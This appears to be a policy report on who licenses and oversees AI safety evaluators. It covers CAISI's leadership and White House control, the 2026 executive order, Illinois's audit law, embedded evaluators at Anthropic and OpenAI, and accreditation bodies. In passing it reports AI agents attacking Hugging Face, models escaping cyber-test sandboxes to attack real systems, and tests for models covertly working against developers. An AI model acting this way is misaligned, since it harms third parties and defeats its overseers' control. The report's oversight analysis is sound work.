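Chris Fall took over CAISI and resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters, according to the Taiwanese report *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (TechNews, 2026). The government gave no reason (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). Nothing public connects Fall's departure to pressure over a test or a developer. The head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since then.

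In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer that asks for a stronger tester may hope to influence it, but a well-funded CAISI would also depend less on developers for knowledge and equipment.

Reports of White House control over CAISI began in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized an article in the news outlet The Information. According to an unnamed White House official, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, told The Information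 that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House became involved at the request of the department that was supposed to supervise CAISI.

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

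The vacancy, Fall's resignation and the halt in publication are well established. The evidence for the new reporting line comes from anonymous sources, though they spoke to two news organizations and included people inside the administration who had no obvious reason to embarrass it. No source in either account described the White House changing a finding or favoring a developer. The record so far shows that the White House could interfere with CAISI's work and that outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

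### The June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order's voluntary framework, under which developers would work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. The government would use classified tests of cyber capabilities to identify "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, and agencies had until August 1 to design the framework.

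Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers and the government would together choose the "trusted partners" that receive early access. The stated purpose is to help protect critical infrastructure. This choice is similar to approving testers, although the order does not create a list of approved testers. Evaluators also need early access to find problems before release, so being a trusted partner could be worth as much to an evaluator as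 a license. A developer or administration that disliked an evaluator would have a say in whether it was chosen.

The framework is officially optional, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or permit requirement. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and warned that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggested that companies might still feel obliged to take part, because refusing could invite national security scrutiny and damage their reputations.

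Events soon supported that prediction. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. In October the national security law publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. These actions may have had good security reasons, but they also show that the department that would license IVOs can already put strong pressure on individual developers. The FRONTIER Act would limit some of this power by requiring the government to use the bill's own emergency procedure to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

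The administration has disclosed little about how the framework operates. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore have no good way to check how the government chooses trusted partners or whether it treats competing developers alike.

### When direction becomes political pressure

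Elected governments are entitled to direct agencies, since voters can remove a president who sets poor priorities for AI testing but not a technical director. Several departments also have a stake in AI security, and someone has to settle their disagreements. The White House official who spoke to The Information cited coordination problems with Commerce as the reason for moving CAISI's leaders. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Political supervision can also guard against capture by industry, since an unsupervised licensing office may come to depend on the companies and testers it deals with every day.

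The Constitution also limits the alternative. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not shield the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. The Court has historically given Congress more room to protect lower officials whom a department head appoints, and the official who licenses IVOs might be one of them. But a statute that tried to make that official fully independent would likely be challenged in court.

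Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a report on how a model helped someone break into a power company's network could teach attackers to do the same. CAISI may have had similar reasons for withholding some of its research, and the order's benchmarks are classified because they concern cyberattacks.

Critics worry that political control will distort technical judgments. Some told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry. If so, political control would be a means of industry capture, since a developer could lobby the White House without approaching the technical staff. The danger is greater for a licensing office, because it can decide who stays in business. An official who takes daily instructions could favor a tester that is gentle with a friendly company, or license one eager to find fault with an unfriendly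 company.

Separating general policy from individual cases resolves much of this disagreement. A president can reasonably tell a licensing office to give priority to cyber risks, or to demand stronger security from every IVO. A call to the office about one applicant is much harder to defend, because the statute already states what applicants must show. The June draft of the Great American AI Act comes close to making this distinction. It would require CAISI's director to consult the White House science office and several departments on evaluation methods, and it gives them no part in licensing decisions, but it does not forbid them to intervene.

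Secrecy is also harder to justify for licensing than for testing. The government may need to conceal how a model carried out an attack, but it can usually explain why an applicant failed without revealing that. If the reason is sensitive, for example because a foreign government owns the applicant, Commerce could tell a congressional committee in private.

### An unwelcome finding

Suppose an evaluator holds a two-year license under the June draft. In the license's twentieth month, the evaluator concludes that a developer has not done enough to stop its model from helping people build biological weapons. The administration has just chosen that model for wide use in government and praised its safety. The evaluator publishes a summary, which its contract allows, and the finding embarrasses the White House two months before the evaluator applies to renew its license.

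CAISI's director must find that "every element" of the evaluator's plan is adequate for every category of catastrophic risk. A director determined to find a weakness could find one in most plans. The director could also conclude that progress in AI has made some of the evaluator's methods obsolete, which will often be true of at least one method. Nobody would need to mention the finding or put an instruction in writing. A White House official's remark that the evaluator seemed unreliable might be enough, especially if the director before last had lasted less than a week in the job.

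The director might refuse the renewal or leave the application unanswered. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, a license for continuing work normally stays in force until the agency decides on a renewal application, provided that the holder applied on time. Customers may still hesitate to sign a contract with an evaluator whose status is in doubt.

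If the director refused, the evaluator could sue, though a small evaluator could run out of money before it won. A court would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or broke the law, but judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency's technical assessments. The evaluator would need evidence that its methods were no worse than those of IVOs whose licenses CAISI had renewed. The draft provides for expert panels to advise on licenses. A panel's support would be valuable evidence, but the draft does not require the panel's advice to be public.

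A refusal could also be honest, since the evaluator's biological tests may really have been out of date and its finding wrong for that reason. The draft lets CAISI order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, so a director acting in good faith could have another IVO repeat the work before deciding on the renewal. If the second IVO reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to justify refusing the first. Refusing renewal without this check would be a reason for suspicion.

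The FRONTIER Act would strengthen this evaluator's position because its license would not automatically come up for renewal. Commerce would have to find grounds to revoke it, and the general law would usually require written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking it. But a mediocre IVO could also keep its license for years unless Commerce actively looked for faults. Renewal at fixed intervals would be safer if a different official, or the expert panel, had to agree to any refusal.

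Whatever the director's reasons, other IVOs would notice that the evaluator lost its license after publishing bad news, and some would probably write more cautious reports. This would affect every developer they assessed, and no court case would reverse it unless the public could see convincing reasons for the refusal.

### The international network

CAISI's predecessor helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", as CAISI's did, and describes the members' joint work more precisely.

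The institutes' main shared activity is joint testing. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and compared their results. Later exercises covered several languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The first exercise raised the question of how far small differences in method can change a result. Such differences make a compromised institute harder to catch, because a suspiciously favorable result may have an innocent technical explanation.

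The network has no system for approving private testers, and it does not give companies licenses or any other official status. Its founding mission covers research, testing, guidance and cooperation among countries at different stages of AI development. Members may hire private firms or share their tools, but that does not oblige other members to trust the firms. For now, political pressure on CAISI could distort its contributions to joint work, but it could not make another country approve a bad tester.

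Mutual recognition would change that, with much the same trade-off as between American states. If all ten founding members accepted any tester licensed by one of them, small countries could use experts they lacked the staff to assess. But a tester that owed its license to a friendly minister in one country would also gain access to the other nine.

Wrongful revocations might also spread. If members agreed to honor each other's revocations, one government could shut a critic out of ten markets. But without such an agreement, a tester that had lost its license for falsifying results could keep working in other member countries. A sensible agreement would have each member review the evidence for a revocation before following it, which is only possible if the revoking country shares its reasons.

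Accreditation bodies in other fields send assessors to inspect one another before they extend this kind of trust. AI institutes could do the same, but classified tests and unpublished decisions would give the assessors little to examine. Many of the leading developers are American, so a smaller member might also fear losing access to their models if it suspended its recognition of CAISI's licenses. An agreement could reduce that fear by letting an independent panel suspend recognition, so that no single country would have to accuse the United States.

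### The British institute's legal position

The UK AI Security Institute has much more funding than CAISI but no firmer legal foundation. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament establishes it or defines its powers, so ministers can set its priorities, change its budget or merge it with another body without new legislation. It relies on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, and it does not license private testers.

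British law requires departments, with some exceptions, to recruit civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, so a minister cannot simply install a loyalist as the institute's director. The law does not stop a minister from directing the institute's work or keeping a report unpublished. Neither institute has a statute to rely on, so if CAISI has suffered more disruption, it is probably because of its small budget and how the two governments have behaved.

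This matters little while the British institute only tests models and publishes research. If Britain gave it the power to approve private testers, ministers would control an accrediting body through the same informal channels they use for the rest of their department. Parliament could let ministers set the institute's budget and priorities but forbid them to intervene in decisions about particular testers.

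## Illinois and the evaluators that AI developers choose themselves

Illinois has no body that approves AI auditors, so state officials can't pressure one. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers will hire their own auditors. The audits begin in 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already arranging in the autumn of 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. The terms they set give some idea of how a market works when developers choose their own evaluators.

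### What the law requires

The audit duty applies to frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the definitions closely follow those in California's 2025 law, which counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

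Covered developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the developer's own use of its models, among other things. An independent third party audits the developer's compliance annually. A compliance audit differs from a test of a model, and it can show that a developer followed its framework without showing that the framework was any good.

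The act also sets access, retention and publication requirements for the audit results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. So outsiders should learn something about each auditor's findings, which California's law does not guarantee.

The act says much less about the auditor, who need only be "competent" and "financially independent". A column in the Chicago Tribune, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complained that the act describes "a profession that does not exist".

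### Who decides that an auditor is competent

The developer first decides whether an auditor is competent, by hiring one. The Attorney General may then review that decision, because only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Civil penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer hired an auditor who plainly could not do the work, the Attorney General could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit required by the act. A court would then have to decide what "competent" means.

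This is a slow way to approve auditors. A ruling is unlikely before 2029, and it would concern only one auditor. The penalty would fall on the developer, so the auditor could keep working for anyone still willing to hire it. A $1 million penalty is also less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

The Attorney General also has to find out that something is wrong. The published results may help. The confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* may also help, since a developer's employees would be among the first to notice a careless auditor.

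"Financially independent" will be harder to apply than "competent". The developer has to hire the auditor, so payment for the audit cannot by itself disqualify anyone. The act leaves open whether free computing power, a separate consulting contract or heavy reliance on one client would disqualify an auditor. A careful developer cannot get an answer in advance, so it may hire a famous accounting or consulting firm regardless of the firm's skill at testing models. The Attorney General could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidance before 2028.

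The loose wording is defensible, because a list of approved evaluators drawn up in 2026 would have contained a few small organizations and might have made it harder for better ones to enter later. Virginia has chosen to decide first who can be an auditor. Its legislature told a commission to recommend a licensing scheme for auditors, and may consider a bill in early 2027.

Carpenter and Moss's capture test hardly applies to Illinois. The legislature left the choice of auditor to the AI industry, so the industry does not need to influence a public decision about who may audit. OpenAI publicly supported the plan for compulsory audits, but a developer could support the plan as easily for its safety benefits as for the freedom to choose an auditor.

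### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer's offices) continuing access similar to an employee's. The next month the company admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

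METR is fairly free to publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

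Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out the company's own criteria for who qualifies. Evaluators should have expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations go wrong, and should be independent, which excludes holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria are much like those a state agency would write, but here the company being evaluated writes and applies them.

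On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

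Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year and could survive losing Anthropic's money, so it is less financially dependent than a small evaluator with one large client. But it has built part of its business on Anthropic's Claude, and a damaging evaluation of Anthropic could hurt a valuable commercial relationship. An outside admitting body might still approve Accenture, perhaps after requiring the firm to separate Faculty's evaluators from the staff who work with Claude, but no such body has asked for this.

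Anthropic has been open about the weakness. It would still prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. This disclosure is useful to readers, but Anthropic still chose Accenture itself.

METR's first reports after the October announcement show the value and limits of deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had announced for the embedded team. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could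 publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on the redacted evidence.

On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was evidently willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers still cannot check much of the reasoning behind its conclusions. An admitting body that wanted to re-examine such an evaluation would need a legal right to see what the developer had removed.

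### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
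| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI chose the organizations and influenced what they would look for. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. In Transluce's case, OpenAI also approves the individual staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Security screening is hard to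 avoid when outsiders handle unreleased models. But a developer that can reject individuals could also exclude an especially stubborn investigator, and only the two organizations would know.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and can also request redactions of non-public information. However, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo can similarly explain the limits on its work, and OpenAI may not ask it to redact a finding merely because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms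 quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These terms improve on OpenAI's earlier ones, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing, according to the contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under the newer terms, a developer can request redactions but the assessor is free to complain about them, so the developer is less able to suppress a report.

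They still fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

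Because the contracts are short, OpenAI can also drop an assessor it dislikes by letting the pilot end, without having to expel it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates the next assessment.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz praises all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make models safer, but an admitting body would still want to know whether Goodfire should count as an independent assessor, since it recently turned down such an offer and might receive another.

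### The inquiry that ran on OpenAI's credits

METR also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

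METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts credits for research. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. Gyges argues that credits are the main product developers sell, so accepting millions of dollars' worth is not financial independence. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that Anthropic could throw it out, and that an accountant with such close personal ties to a client would have to step aside.

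The credits look like the least serious of these problems. METR spent them on the investigation and could not have used them to pay salaries. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and the $400,000 in credits was less than 0.6 percent of that sum. METR could probably have bought the credits itself and avoided an easy objection. But it could get OpenAI's internal records only from OpenAI, so even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's consent to do this kind of work.

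If related models share a blind spot, an evaluator that analyzes a model using another from the same family might miss misconduct that an unrelated model would catch. An admitting body could require evaluators to repeat important parts of an analysis with a model from one of the developer's competitors.

Gyges makes a strong case that personal ties create a risk, but does not identify a finding that METR softened, and METR's later disagreement with Anthropic counts somewhat against the charge. Under the Illinois act, though, the ties might not matter at all, because the condition that Kalkar and colleagues quote concerns financial independence. An evaluator who is a friend of the developer's managers could meet that condition, while one that accepted free credits could fail it.

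### Could the evaluators form a closed club?

Evaluators have begun to write common rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot, and has a separate policy on its independence. Such disclosures let readers compare engagements, but they do not show that an evaluator is competent, and they depend on evaluators to report their own conflicts honestly.

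A more ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), calls for the evaluation field to set up an accreditation program with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. It also calls for standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for favorable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the authors, although the paper notes that authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers.

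Such an accreditation program could become Illinois's admitting body without a vote in the legislature. A developer worried about whether its auditor counts as "competent" would hire an accredited one to be safe. The Attorney General might then treat accreditation as good evidence of competence, and a court might agree. After that, auditors without accreditation would struggle to find work.

The founders could then protect themselves without doing anything obviously improper. For example, they could require each applicant to have completed two assessments using non-public information. This would seem a reasonable test of experience, but only developers can grant access to that information, so the rule would favor evaluators whom developers had already chosen. If Stigler was right, the rule would protect the founders only when developers also preferred evaluators they already knew.

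This is less likely for now because AEF-1 does not confer a license and a developer can bring a large newcomer into the field, as Anthropic did by choosing Accenture. Antitrust law is another obstacle. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state licensing board controlled by practicing dentists was not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it. A private group of evaluators with no state supervision would have an even weaker claim to immunity if it shut out a rival.

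Brundage and colleagues anticipate part of the danger, proposing a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. The risk of capture would fall further if people who do not sell evaluations decided on membership applications, and if applicants could complete a trial assessment instead of showing a history of privileged access.

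### Speed and access against control of the list

The best argument for letting developers choose is that they have already given evaluators access. Anthropic had a METR team working about a month after promising access, while California has until 2028 to write its entry rules. The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, but it is right that an evaluator who arrives just before release cannot observe training.

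Developers also know which evaluators are good, because their researchers can tell a thorough test from a superficial one more easily than a new state office could. A company afraid of its own models has reason to want thorough tests. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting embedded assessments now, before every detail is settled, with continuous access, detailed reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate disputes. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months do not yet amount to continuous access.

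But developers' judgment of outside testers has already failed in an important case. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems or uploaded malicious software. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and three developers had breaches involving one vendor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Whoever made the original mistake, several sophisticated customers relied on the same supplier and did not discover the problem in time. An admitting body might have missed it too, but after the first incident it could have suspended the vendor's listing and warned every other customer, which no single developer had the authority to do.

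Developers also consider more than competence when they hire an evaluator. They may prefer one that is pleasant to work with, asks for little access and does not publish awkward reports, and they can act on that preference without giving a reason. A proposal in Tech Policy Press to pool developers' money would weaken the financial tie, but companies could still act on such preferences if each picked its own evaluator. A rejected evaluator cannot appeal, and the public never learns which organizations a developer turned down.

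## Laboratory accreditation and the certification of AI management systems

A developer can choose its own auditor while someone else judges whether that auditor is competent. Companies do this whenever they buy an accredited certificate, and one such certificate already exists for AI. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. (ISO and IEC are private international organizations that publish technical standards.) The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private American body, accredited Schellman for this work. For this one service, ANAB is therefore the answer to Desai's question of who audits the AI auditors.

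### From Anthropic's certificate upwards

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organization should manage its AI work, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a routine for correcting faults. The certifier checks that the organization has these arrangements and follows them, but does not test the organization's models.

Schellman must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organizations that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, after Anthropic's announcement, so the first certifiers received accreditation before that standard was final. ANAB must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Regional groups of accreditation bodies check their members against that standard, and a worldwide association, Global ACI, checks the regional groups.

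| Status | Who pays | Who decides | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's certificate | Anthropic | Schellman staff who did not do the audit | Schellman |
| Schellman's accreditation | Schellman | People at ANAB who did not assess Schellman | ANAB |
| ANAB's international recognition | Accreditation bodies, through dues and lent staff | Representatives of other accreditation bodies | The regional group |
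| The regional group's recognition | Accreditation bodies, in the same way | A committee of Global ACI | Global ACI |

At every step, the money comes from organizations that want to gain or keep approval. ANAB cannot cancel Anthropic's certificate, but if it withdrew Schellman's accreditation, Anthropic would have to move to another accredited certifier or accept an unaccredited certificate.

ANAB's Dutch counterpart, RvA, accredited the British certification group BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, and its British counterpart, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), ran a pilot to accredit certifiers for the standard. These accreditations are for firms that audit AI management systems. Organizations that test models have no equivalent to apply for because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist.

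### Fees and impartiality

ISO/IEC 17011, *Conformity assessment* (2017), defines impartiality as "presence of objectivity". Conflicts of interest must be absent or resolved so that they do not harm the accreditation body's later work. An accreditation body may not offer the services it accredits or advise applicants on how to pass. The people who assess an applicant may not decide whether to accredit it.

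The standard also requires "balanced representation of interested parties with no single party predominating", as quoted in UKAS's *CPM 1050 PAF PAC Terms of Reference* (2026). Interested parties include the accredited organizations, their clients, trade associations, government and consumer groups. If certifiers held a third of the seats on a committee and AI developers another third, no single party would predominate, but the two together could outvote everyone else. At UKAS the committee only makes the directors aware of its members' views, which limits both the harm a lopsided committee could do and the benefit of a balanced one.

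Accredited organizations must "pay fees as determined by the accreditation body", and the largest gap in the standard is that it doesn't limit how much of the body's income may come from one of them. This hardly matters to a body that accredits thousands of laboratories. But a body that accredited only AI evaluators might have eight of them, and if they paid equal fees, removing one would cost it an eighth of its income.

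An accreditation body has some financial reasons not to be lenient. It earns its assessment fee whether the applicant passes or fails, and it can charge for a return visit when it finds faults. Customers would also value its approval less if it became known for passing everyone. But its reputation might take years to suffer, while losing a large client would affect its next budget.

European law also requires national accreditation bodies to be independent of the organizations they assess and of commercial pressures, as *Independence, objectivity and impartiality*, from the German body DAkkS, explains. UKAS, the British body, has its assessors sign a declaration of conflicts of interest. A declaration can reveal that an assessor owns shares in an applicant, but it does nothing about the accreditation body's own need for the applicant's fees.

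### How accreditation bodies evaluate one another

Peer evaluation is the main check on an accreditation body, and mutual recognition depends on it. If a regional group finds one member competent, the other members promote acceptance of the certificates and test reports issued by organizations that member has accredited. The current procedure comes from IAF/ILAC (2025), the joint rules of the two associations that Global ACI has replaced.

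1. The accreditation body applies for each kind of work that it wants recognized. It must already have handled at least one accreditation of each kind.
2. A management committee picks a team of evaluators from other accreditation bodies. Nobody may join who worked for the applicant or advised it in the previous three years, and the applicant can object to the choice.
3. The applicant hands over its documents and a self-assessment at least three months before the visit.
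4. The team spends about a week reading files and interviewing staff. It also watches the applicant's assessors examine a laboratory or certifier, choosing from a list of assessments that the applicant supplies.
5. The team presents its findings, and the applicant explains what caused each fault and corrects it.
6. Separate reviewers summarize the case for a group drawn from the members, which decides without the applicant or the team taking part.

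The group can approve the applicant, attach conditions, wait for more corrections, suspend an existing member for up to six months or withdraw its recognition. The member can appeal. Each member is re-evaluated every four years, and most of the new team must not have served on the last one.

UKAS says that more than ten evaluators spend at least a week on site each time they inspect it, and that it last passed in November 2024. European Accreditation, the regional group for Europe and some of its neighbors, scheduled 21 evaluations for 2026 and had carried out 12 by the end of June, according to its *EA Report to Global ACI & Regions* (2026).

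Members still have reasons to evaluate one another leniently. A body that receives a harsh report will later supply evaluators of its own, and they may visit the country of the evaluator who wrote it. Evaluators also have a personal incentive, because trainees become full evaluators, and evaluators become team leaders, on the strength of positive feedback, including feedback from the bodies they evaluated. The management committee reviews negative feedback before acting on it, so a strict evaluator can survive a complaint. Members also share a reputation. If a group expelled a national body, customers might ask why the other members had vouched for it, and every laboratory that relied on the body would suffer, including the good ones.

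Outsiders cannot easily tell how often any of this changes a result, because the reports are confidential. An evaluated body can ask the committee to release its report to particular parties, who must also keep it confidential. European Accreditation names ten bodies that gained or kept recognition in the first half of 2026, but a list of "new and remaining signatories" would omit any that lost it. The organization also records an extraordinary evaluation of Montenegro's national body, without giving a reason, so members do sometimes examine a fellow member outside the normal schedule. A high pass rate could mean that weak applicants improve or drop out before the vote, or equally that evaluators approve them despite their weaknesses.

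A team could approve an accreditation body's certification work without watching the body assess a certifier of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 certification falls under management system certification, along with quality management, information security and many other subjects. The rules usually require the team to watch one assessment in that category, and it can be of a quality management certifier. The team should also read a representative sample of files from narrower subjects, which may include a few on AI.

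A separate heading for AI evaluators would force the teams to look at this area, but it would take years to create. For example, European Accreditation has had trained evaluators for biobanking, the storage of biological samples for research, since 2023. Its members brought the biobanking recognition agreement into effect in May 2025, but the agreement will start only when two national bodies have passed evaluation. Several underwent evaluation in 2026.

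### The merger that created Global ACI

Until the end of 2025, there were two worldwide accreditation associations, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and IAF for certifiers. Global ACI took over from both on January 1, 2026, with members and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026). One recognition arrangement replaces the previous two.

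The associations had decided to merge in 2019, but could not get the unanimous approval they needed. Supporters then founded a new organization under New Zealand law. In February 2025 an advisory board to the German government recommended staying out of it (DAkkS, *German Accreditation Advisory Board*, 2025). Most of the board's reasons concerned profit-making, competition law and the new body's lack of legal standing, but one concerned capture directly, because accredited organizations could become voting members and so help write the rules for the bodies that supervise them.

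DAkkS was right that this mixes two roles, though how much it matters depends on how many votes the accredited organizations hold. Industry is also involved in Germany's own arrangement, since the Federation of German Industries holds a third of the shares in DAkkS.

In September 2025 the European members agreed to apply for membership, according to European Accreditation's *Result of the EA extraordinary General Assembly* (2025). They also asked the association to delete a phrase allowing it to "engage in trade" and to ensure that its rules could not override national law. DAkkS's *41 WTO countries demand significant changes to GLOBAC documents* (2025), a sharper account of the same meeting, says the Europeans would consider leaving if the changes were not made. Lawyers for the two sides settled the main points by the end of November.

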